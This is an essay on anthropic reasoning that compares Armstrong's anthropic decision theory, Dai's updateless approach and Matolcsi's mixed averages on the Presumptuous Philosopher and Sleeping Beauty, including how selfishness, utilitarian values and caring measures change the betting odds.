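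An ADT agent accepts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility given the linking and the outsider's probabilities. In one of Armstrong's examples, each Beauty has an independent 50 per cent chance of liking the coupon's colour enough to value it 5p more. The Beauties can rely on deciding alike if the price is below £2/3 or above £2/3 plus 5p. They can't rely on this at prices in between, because a Beauty who likes the colour might buy when one who doesn't would not.

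Armstrong doesn't claim that ADT is the ideal decision theory, and the theory is incomplete for agents who would disagree about how to share the gains from cooperating. But linkings determine whose bets the philosopher should count. If some philosophers are altruistic and others selfish, believing that they will all bet alike won't make them do so. The altruist therefore counts only the other altruists' bets.

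### The philosopher's bet

Armstrong's version of the Presumptuous Philosopher has 10^12 observers in the smaller universe and 10^36 in the larger, so the philosopher bets at 10^24 to one. In Bostrom's version the ratio of observers is 10^12, and Armstrong's results can be converted by substituting that ratio for 10^24.

Under the odds rule, neither kind of utilitarian bets like Bostrom's philosopher if each universe has only one philosopher. The total utilitarian bets at the full ratio only if the expected number of philosophers grows in proportion to the universe. If T1 had one philosopher and T2 had a million, the total utilitarian would back T2 at up to a million to one, and the average utilitarian would back T1 at the same odds.

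Armstrong uses the simplest case that meets the condition. With Bostrom's numbers, that is one philosopher under T1 and a trillion under T2. The total utilitarian now backs T2 at a trillion to one, because a trillion people win the bet if T2 is true. A selfish philosopher knows that the others will bet the same way but doesn't care what they win. This philosopher wins one bet if T2 is true and loses one if T1 is true, so the odds are even.

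Armstrong suspects that readers usually picture the philosopher as selfish and Beauty as caring about all her wakings, which may be why their intuitions about the two cases differ. This suggestion partly answers Carlsmith, who argued that anyone who accepts one third in Sleeping Beauty should also accept the philosopher's conclusion. The answer is partial because it can explain why someone would bet differently in the two cases, but not why their credences should differ.

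The philosopher must also be almost perfectly selfish to bet at even odds. Suppose the philosopher values a dollar won by any other philosopher at a millionth of a dollar of their own. Under T2 there are a trillion others, so a dollar for everyone is worth about a million dollars to the philosopher. Under T1 nobody else is betting, so it is worth just one dollar. The philosopher will therefore back T2 at about a million to one. Most people care about strangers at least that much, though perhaps not in a way that adds up over a trillion of them.

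### Two kinds of selfishness

"Selfish" is also ambiguous. A selfish agent must care about some future version of itself to have any reason to decide anything, but there are different ways to define which versions count. A physically selfish agent cares about one particular body. A psychologically selfish agent cares about whichever copy exists if there is only one, but doesn't care about a copy that exists alongside it. Armstrong gives the two possible Beauties separate names, Beauty and Snow White. On heads only one of them exists, with equal chances for each. The table shows what buying the coupon is worth to a selfish Beauty.

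| World | Probability | Physically selfish | Psychologically selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads, only Beauty exists | 1/4 | −x | −x |
| Heads, only Snow White exists | 1/4 | 0 | −x |
| Tails, both exist | 1/2 | 1 − x | 1 − x |

At a price of £x, the physically selfish Beauty expects to gain £(1/2 − 3x/4), so she will pay up to £2/3, as a total utilitarian would. The psychologically selfish Beauty expects to gain £(1/2 − x), so she will pay up to £1/2, as an average utilitarian would.

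The philosopher's odds split in the same way. Suppose that any of the 10^12 philosophers in T2 was equally likely to be the single one in T1. A particular philosopher then certainly exists if T2 is true, but has only a one-in-a-trillion chance of existing if T1 is true:

Physically selfish: (1/2 × 1) : (1/2 × 10^−12) = 10^12 : 1 on T2

Psychologically selfish: (1/2 × 1) : (1/2 × 1) = 1 : 1

A philosopher who cares only about their own body bets just as Bostrom's philosopher does. The reasoning uses the lottery behind SIA, but the chance of never existing affects what the philosopher stands to lose instead of what they believe.

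In the paper's discussion of the philosopher, Armstrong writes only "selfish", without specifying which kind, and gives even odds, which are correct only for psychological selfishness. The wording may be left over from an earlier stage of the theory. In *Anthropic Decision Theory IV*, Armstrong (2011) recognised only one kind of selfishness, which always led to the same bets as average utilitarianism. A reader questioned the even odds in a comment on *Anthropics*, a LessWrong discussion post. The reader pointed out that if T2 has more philosophers, some of them have no counterpart in T1 and wouldn't be there to lose the bet. For example, a button might do nothing in the small universe, but in the large one kill everybody who wouldn't have existed if the universe had been small. A philosopher couldn't know that it was safe to press. The reader concluded that the odds are even only if a philosopher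 who is missing from the small universe identifies with exactly one person who lives there.

This is correct, and almost the definition of psychological selfishness. Just before the question, Armstrong had written in the same thread that the result "depends a lot on your utility function and how you value your copies", which applies to the selfish philosopher too.

The even odds also depend on how the copies are divided between worlds. In the comments on Armstrong's 2011 post, a reader called Manfred proposed a second coin toss that puts the two people from the tails world into separate one-person worlds. An average utilitarian will then pay £2/3 for the coupon instead of £1/2, although each person who buys it gains or loses the same amount as before. Armstrong responded by tightening the principle about inside details, so that two situations count as the same only if they have the same worlds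 with the same number of people in each.

### The candy-bar objection

Another critic on LessWrong argued that Armstrong's "selfish" agents don't maximise what a selfish person would want. The critic compared two cases in which a fair coin is tossed, there is one person on heads and two on tails, and each person who bets on tails wins a candy bar if the coin lands tails. In the first case, you are equally likely to be any of the three people, so a bet on tails wins you 2/3 of a candy bar on average. In the second, you have a 1/2 chance of being the person on heads and a 1/4 chance of being each person on tails, so the same bet wins you 1/2 on average. An ADT agent who averages the winnings of the people in each world values the bet at 1/2 in both cases, and one who adds them up values it at 2/3 in both. No single ADT preference gives the right value in both cases.

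Armstrong replied that the cases were underspecified, because the critic had given the chance of being each person without the rule that produced it. If the rule is SSA, the coin must be biased two to one towards tails in the first case and fair in the second, and a selfish ADT agent pays 2/3 and then 1/2, as it should. The critic insisted that the coin was fair in both cases. But then SIA gives the chances in the first case and SSA gives those in the second, so the world is the same in both cases and only the rule differs. Armstrong asked for a change that would alter those chances without altering any fact that an outsider could use. The critic suggested varying how long Beauty stays awake, but if she can sense the time, that is ordinary evidence, which ADT can take into account.

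Armstrong's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. The distinction between the two kinds of selfishness also helps. If the rule for credence is SIA, the coin is fair in the first case and biased two to one towards heads in the second, and a physically selfish agent pays the right price in both. But the critic was right to be suspicious of the label, since matching a selfish person's expected winnings requires choosing the kind of selfishness that fits the rule. In a later post, *Anthropic probabilities*, Armstrong withdrew the claim that questions about such probabilities have no answer. He now argued that each question has several versions with their own answers, and that decision theory determines which version matters for a given choice.

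### Can an updateless agent be selfish?

Dai raised a different problem in the discussion of Armstrong's 2011 post. A selfish person in the incubator learns that she is in Room 1, which is occupied however the coin lands, and must decide how much to pay for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Armstrong answered that before learning her room, she would have committed to paying up to 2/3 of a dollar, because on tails she might have been in Room 2 and not had to pay. Once she knows her room, she wants to pay only 1/2. Learning her room has changed her preferences as well as her information, because she used to care about the average over both rooms and now cares only about Room 1. If she doesn't stick to her earlier commitments, someone could exploit the change to take money from her.

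Dai then described a case with no uncertainty about the number of people. Someone tosses a coin, tells 99 out of 100 people how it landed, and tells the last one the opposite. You hear "heads". You should pay up to 99 cents for a ticket that pays $1 on heads, a figure Armstrong got by averaging over all 100 people. But in Room 1, Armstrong had averaged only over people who might still be the bettor. Here, averaging only over the people who heard "heads" gives a price of 50 cents, as if you had heard nothing. Armstrong first thought that the bettor must also use the fact that hearing "heads" is much more likely if the coin landed heads.

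A selfish philosopher would face the same choice after a physics experiment that favoured T1. Averaging over everyone gives the average utilitarian's odds of a million to one in favour of T1. Averaging only over those who saw the result leaves the odds even, so the experiment was a waste of money. A selfish agent can avoid this by always averaging over everyone, but then it keeps betting like an average utilitarian even after it learns which person it is.

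In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Dai doubts that updateless agents can have human-like selfish values. A selfish agent could be built by making its utility depend on its own perceptions, or by having it start out caring about everyone and then, with each observation, stop caring about anyone who hasn't made the same observation. Both designs are unstable, because the agent would want to change itself. A comment under the post gives an example. You are about to be copied, and one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two for the other copy. Before the copying, you want it to choose the two units, since you might be either copy, but a selfish copy will take the one. Building a fixed description of the agent into its values from the start would solve this, but people aren't born with a detailed description of themselves in their brains.

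A reader suggested using a pointer instead of a description, just as an address in a computer's memory refers to whatever that computer has stored there. This seems enough for everyday selfishness, but it doesn't settle the philosopher's bet. The two kinds of selfishness differ in universes where I don't exist, and a pointer to "me" doesn't determine who counts as me there.

Armstrong also thinks that selfishness is not a stable concept, since agents who can change their definition of it will have a motive to do so. Dai says that a human whose values have narrowed with experience could either freeze them as they are now or decide that the narrowing was a mistake and undo it. But someone who goes back to the values they had before their first observation is no longer selfish, and the philosopher's odds again depend on whether they add up everyone's welfare or average it.

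## Whether the paradox is solved or moved into preferences

Bostrom objected to the philosopher's certainty, which an updateless philosopher does not have. A total utilitarian who bets on T2 at a trillion to one still gives T1 a weight of one half, and can admit to the physicists that the experiment may well favour T1. The philosopher accepts those odds because far more people win the bet if T2 is true. On this view, the paradox is solved because it came from mistaking a ratio of stakes for a ratio of probabilities.

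Armstrong took a strong version of this position in *Anthropic probabilities and cost functions*, arguing that SIA and SSA probabilities don't exist until you specify some details of your preferences. For example, to say that you "would expect" to see something a tenth of the time, you have to decide whether "you" means one person, all your copies or some weighted average of them.

The updateless treatment also suggests why intuitions about the case conflict. Most people care about the total amount of welfare and also about how well the average person lives, so both bets appeal to them. Suppose someone gives a value of 1 to each dollar added to the average, and an extra value of s to each dollar that anyone receives. If everyone bets, their odds are:

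T2 : T1 = (1 + 10^36 × s) : (1 + 10^24 × s)

If s is 10^−36, the odds are 2:1, and if s is 10^−30, they are about a million to one. Mixed values can therefore produce any odds between the average utilitarian's and the total utilitarian's. In this formula, though, the total matters more as the population grows, so a person with mixed values should side with the total utilitarian more readily in a case with 10^36 people than in Sleeping Beauty, which has only two wakings. But many people accept one third as Beauty's credence in heads and reject the Presumptuous Philosopher's conclusion. To fit their intuitions, a mixture would need a cap on how much the total can count.

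### The same advice for a different reason

The paradox may only have moved, because the total utilitarian gives the same advice as Bostrom's philosopher. Both tell the physicists to skip their experiment and build the power plant as if T2 were true. Anyone who found that absurd as a conclusion about physics will probably find it absurd as a conclusion about ethics.

A reader of Dai's 2009 post on the case objected that UDT, though it corrects some mistakes in the usual decision theories, doesn't answer the questions and "pushes the buck to unspecified 'preference'". Dai replied that the connection could still teach us something, since a person with strong views about SIA would have to draw conclusions about their own preferences.

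In another discussion, a reader insisted that some anthropic questions must have definite answers, because someone who was copied in many experiments would remember some results coming up more often than others, and those frequencies would be the probabilities. Dai replied with a case in which relying on remembered frequencies leads to a worse policy. In each round, you are A, and someone makes two copies of you, B and C. All three of you guess whether you are A, and each correct guess earns a cake for a further copy of the guesser. Then everyone except A disappears. The survivor remembers having been A every time, but a policy of guessing "not A" earns two cakes a round, while guessing "A" earns only one.

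The reader called removing observers cheating, and pointed out that the frequency of A is one third among everyone who learns their label. That is a sensible way to count, but it requires deciding whom to include. Bostrom's case is even harder because nobody can repeat the universe to find a frequency.

Dai's original post proposed three ways to respond to the link between anthropics and ethics:

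- **Fit your morality to your epistemology.** Someone who is sure that the odds should be even could become an average utilitarian.
- **Fit your epistemology to your morality.** Someone who is sure that everyone counts equally could accept the trillion-to-one bet, or change the weights on T1 and T2.
- **Reject the link.** What you believe shouldn't depend on what you value, as DiGiovanni argues in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*.

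Dai had gone back and forth between adjusting morality and adjusting epistemology. Adjusting morality works less neatly than it first seems to, because the average utilitarian gets even odds when everyone bets but backs T1 at a trillion to one when each universe has a single philosopher. Someone who wanted even odds in both cases would have to change moral theories depending on the number of bettors.

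### Weights as degrees of caring

The weights on T1 and T2 have so far been the physicists' probabilities, so the bet still depends on a belief. The paradox moves entirely into preferences only if the weights are preferences too.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves proposed something like this for quantum mechanics in 2004. According to the many-worlds interpretation, a measurement splits the world into branches, and every possible outcome happens in one of them, so it is hard to say what a 50 per cent chance is a chance of. Greaves argued that people who accept this interpretation don't need to be uncertain about what will happen. They should care about all their future branches, and the numbers we usually call probabilities are the degrees to which a rational person cares about each one. Together, these degrees form a caring measure.

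Greaves didn't leave these weights to personal preference, but built on work by David Deutsch and David Wallace, who had tried to derive the usual quantum probabilities from axioms of rational choice. Greaves conceded that the new reading made one of those axioms less plausible.

No such axioms tell anyone how to weigh T1 against T2. In *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (Dai, 2009), Dai considered four things that the weights on whole possible worlds might mean:

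1. Only one world is real, and the weights are beliefs about which one.
2. All possible worlds are real, and the weights are beliefs about which one you are in.
3. Some worlds are more real than others, and the weights measure how real each one is.
4. All possible worlds are real, and the weights measure how much you care about each.

Dai found all four arbitrary. Weights held before any observations should express total ignorance, but any particular set of weights already contains some information. You could favour worlds that a short computer program can generate, for example, but you would first have to choose a programming language. You could rely on the expectations evolution gave you, but evolution would also have needed a starting point. Dai leaned towards caring because people are "allowed" to have arbitrary values, but acknowledged that this adds another hard problem to those we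 already have about values.

It also changes how to interpret the physicists' argument. Bostrom presents super-duper symmetry as evidence about which theory is true, and it isn't obvious why such evidence should affect how much anyone cares about T1. Perhaps the physicists care more about simple worlds, and the symmetry argument shows that T1 and T2 are about equally simple.

### What a bet can't reveal

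Under the odds rule, a bet depends on each world's weight multiplied by the number of bettors and by the value of a dollar to each bettor. Someone who watches the bet learns only the product, so they can't detect changes in the factors that cancel out. The table gives each factor as a ratio of T2 to T1.

| Bettor | World weight | Bets counted | Value per dollar | Odds on T2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
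| Total utilitarian | 1 : 1 | 10^12 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 10^12 : 1 |
| Believer in SIA who counts only their own bet | 10^12 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 10^12 : 1 |
| Average utilitarian | 1 : 1 | 10^12 : 1 | 1 : 10^12 | 1 : 1 |
| Total utilitarian who penalises large universes | 1 : 10^12 | 10^12 : 1 | 1 : 1 | 1 : 1 |

Olum suggested the penalty in the last row as a rule for belief. It leads to the same bet as average utilitarianism, which is a moral theory. Changing the number of bettors doesn't tell them apart, because with one philosopher in each universe both back T1 at a trillion to one. Choosing whether to create someone whose life would be good but below average would tell them apart, because the average utilitarian says no and the total utilitarian says yes.

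### Discounting people by the length of their description

Dai's attempt to fit morality to epistemology was to discount people by complexity. The idea draws on the universal distribution, which gives a hypothesis a weight of about 2^−L, where L is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. In the same way, a person could count for less the more bits it takes to pick them out of their universe. If everyone is equally easy to find, picking out one person among N takes log2(N) bits:

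T1: log2(10^24) ≈ 80 bits

T2: log2(10^36) ≈ 120 bits

The 40 extra bits divide each person's weight by 2^40, or about 1.1 trillion. T2 has a trillion times as many people, so when everyone bets the odds are:

T2 : T1 = 10^12 : 2^40 ≈ 0.9 : 1

Without the rounding they are exactly even. Someone who adds up everyone's discounted welfare therefore bets like an average utilitarian.

But people may not be equally easy to find. In an essay on the universal distribution, Carlsmith imagines identical people in numbered rooms, where the shortest way to pick someone out is by their room number in binary. In his version, each extra digit divides a person's weight by three. Room 1 needs one digit and room 10 needs four, so the person in room 1 counts 27 times as much as the person in room 10. With Bostrom's numbers, the odds would again be close to even, because nearly all the weight would fall on people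 with low room numbers, who exist under both theories.

Carlsmith finds this discount bizarre as a guide to who you are likely to be, since the people in the rooms don't differ in any way that matters. He says that using it to decide whom to care about is like favouring people with green hats. He imagines apologising to the man in room 100 for not saving his arm and instead giving the man in room 1 a lollipop. Equal weights within each universe would avoid this favouritism, but a person's weight would then depend on how many other people exist, which is the feature of average utilitarianism that the discount was supposed to explain.

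Another difficulty is that the even odds depend on a guess, because nobody knows what the shortest program for finding a person looks like. Carlsmith points out that a program that picks at random from a reference class would behave like SSA, while other programs would behave more like SIA.

They also depend on counting the bits needed to locate a person as well as those needed to describe a universe. In a LessWrong discussion, one reader argued that describing a universe of n people takes about as many bits as writing n, so very large populations must eventually get less weight. Another replied that a program can generate a universe with n people without ever stating n. Either way, this penalty would barely affect T2, because 10^36 takes only slightly more bits to write than 10^24.

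Dai has since rejected this approach to anthropics. *An attempted synthesis on probabilities and infinities* (Matolcsi, 2026) describes one of its stranger results, that a civilisation could make its own people count for more by building the largest obelisk in the universe, because "near the largest obelisk" is a short description. Matolcsi declines to care more about people for that reason.

### Choosing which worlds to care about

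If the weights are preferences, it seems you could choose convenient ones. A reader of Dai's post on the four readings asked why anyone should care about simple worlds when they could adopt a "wishful thinking" prior and care only about worlds where everything turns out well. The philosopher could then stop caring about T1 and ignore the exploding power plant.

Dai replied that people don't value worlds that way, and that they don't choose such a prior for the same reason they don't give everything infinite utility. Suppose someone proved to you that all possible worlds are real. If you still wouldn't spend all your money on lottery tickets, you already care more about simple worlds than about the ones where you win.

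This explains why you can't change your weights at will, but it gives us no way to criticise someone whose weights are strange. A philosopher who cared a trillion times as much about T2 universes as about T1 universes could make the same bet as Bostrom's philosopher without counting observers. The physicists could dislike those values, but they couldn't say the philosopher had made a mistake. This seems to me the most serious drawback of the caring measure.

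Matolcsi finds weighting worlds by how dramatic they are about as appealing as weighting them by mathematical simplicity, which determines only about 0.1 per cent of how much Matolcsi cares about each world. Observation still matters, because it shows which worlds a person can affect. The most dramatic worlds might contain dragons that defy gravity, whereas everything here seems to obey a few simple laws, so a person here probably can't do much for those worlds. Matolcsi estimates, with admittedly invented numbers, that they should have only about 1 per cent of the influence on a decision.

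Another reader, commenting on Dai's post about the philosopher, cared only about the actual world and wanted to help people in whichever of T1 and T2 is true, so would pay a dollar for the experiment. Dai responded with counterfactual mugging. Omega, a perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. On tails it asks you for $100, and on heads it pays you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth $4,950, so you would want your later self to pay on tails for the sake of a heads world that never happened. *Another attempt to explain UDT* explains that the decision affects both worlds and they have equal weight, so learning that the coin landed tails doesn't change what you should do.

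This is a good argument for anyone who expects to meet Omega. It is less persuasive for the philosopher, because T1 and T2 are rival laws of nature and nobody was around before it was settled which one is true. If only one theory is mathematically consistent, the updateless philosopher has given half of their concern to an impossible universe. Dai granted in the same exchange that counterfactual mugging is "trickier" when a digit of pi replaces the coin.

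### Beliefs without bets

Carlsmith, who is open to accepting the philosopher's conclusion, thinks a question of belief remains even if nobody offers the philosopher a bet. A person who wonders whether the universe contains vast numbers of people like them wants to know what is true, and believing that a dog exists is different from loving it.

Carlsmith illustrates the difference with a Sleeping Beauty who gives heads a credence of one half. She can demand $20 on heads in return for risking $10 on tails, because on tails she will make the losing bet twice. When she leaves the room, she can still expect to see heads as much as she would after any other fair toss. He also worries about the credences that an updateless agent starts with. The agent needs them to work out which policy is best, and they may raise anthropic questions of their own.

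*Probabilities are not the right concept* (Matolcsi, 2026) takes the opposite view, that even anticipation is a kind of bet. If you anticipate an event, you spend time thinking about its consequences. If the event doesn't happen, you have wasted that time, and being surprised amounts to losing the bet.

This may be a good account of how the philosopher should spend the afternoon before the experiment. But if thinking about T2 helps everyone who does it, a total utilitarian should spend almost the whole afternoon on T2, and an average utilitarian should divide the time evenly. They agree about the physics and give both theories the same weight, so it would be odd to conclude that they expect different results.

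Matolcsi has a stronger argument for asking which bet someone means, which is that the answer can change with the prize. Beauty can choose between a prize if the coin landed heads and the same prize if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below p. Her probability of heads is the p that makes her indifferent. If the prize is money, two prizes are worth twice as much as one, and p is 1/3. If it is a piece of chocolate, she may think that eating it twice, and forgetting it each time, is no better than eating it once. She then cares only about her chance of getting at least one piece:

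1/2 × p + 1/2 × (1 − (1 − p)^2) = 1/2, so p ≈ 0.38

If the prize is something she values for its own sake, such as a happy planet appearing far away, the answer is 1/3 again. But such a prize doesn't work for the question of whether we live in a simulation, because the planet could appear inside the simulation or outside it. Matolcsi keeps probabilities for everyday questions, such as whether it will rain, but doesn't choose between SIA and SSA, though Matolcsi thinks SIA is generally closer to correct.

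Matolcsi does give betting odds for a version of the Presumptuous Philosopher. The method is to care about several averages at once, each with a fixed maximum weight. With Bostrom's theories, the average over everyone in T1 and T2 universes taken together would get a weight of 10, and the separate averages for T1 and T2 would get 1 each. Nearly everyone in the combined average lives under T2, so the odds are:

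T2 : T1 = (10 + 1) : 1 = 11 : 1

T1 therefore gets 8.3 per cent of the weight, compared with one part in a trillion under SIA. Unlike the simpler mixture, this mixture of total and average values caps the odds in favour of T2 at 11:1, however many people T2 adds.

The method also favors theories that make precise predictions. Suppose two theories both say that a world exists for each of a million values of a physical constant. One theory allows life at all of these values, while its rival allows life at only one, which it specifies. Physicists then measure the constant and find that value. SIA leaves the odds even, because each theory has one inhabited world that matches. Matolcsi would bet almost everything on the rival, which seems more sensible.

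Carlsmith couldn't see why it should matter whether a coin or a law of physics determines the number of observers. Matolcsi answers that a fundamental difference in the laws, unlike a coin toss, can justify taking a separate average for each theory. If a coin had decided between T1 and T2, Matolcsi would count only the combined average and bet at the full trillion to one. Someone with these values can consistently accept one third as the answer to Sleeping Beauty and still reject the philosopher's odds.

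But Matolcsi says the numbers are made up and defends the result on the grounds that it sounds about right. The weights have no independent support, so they shouldn't convince anyone who doesn't already think 11:1 is better than the philosopher's odds.

Dai had raised this problem in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), a list of questions that UDT leaves open. Treating the rival approaches to anthropics as different preferences "seems to sidestep the problem", Dai wrote, and if it is correct, "where are these preferences supposed to come from?" By then Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. The philosopher's bet depends on how much a person in a universe of 10^36 people should count against a person in a universe of 10^24. Hardly anyone has a settled view about that, though people have fairly settled feelings about their families, and some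 about strangers and future generations.
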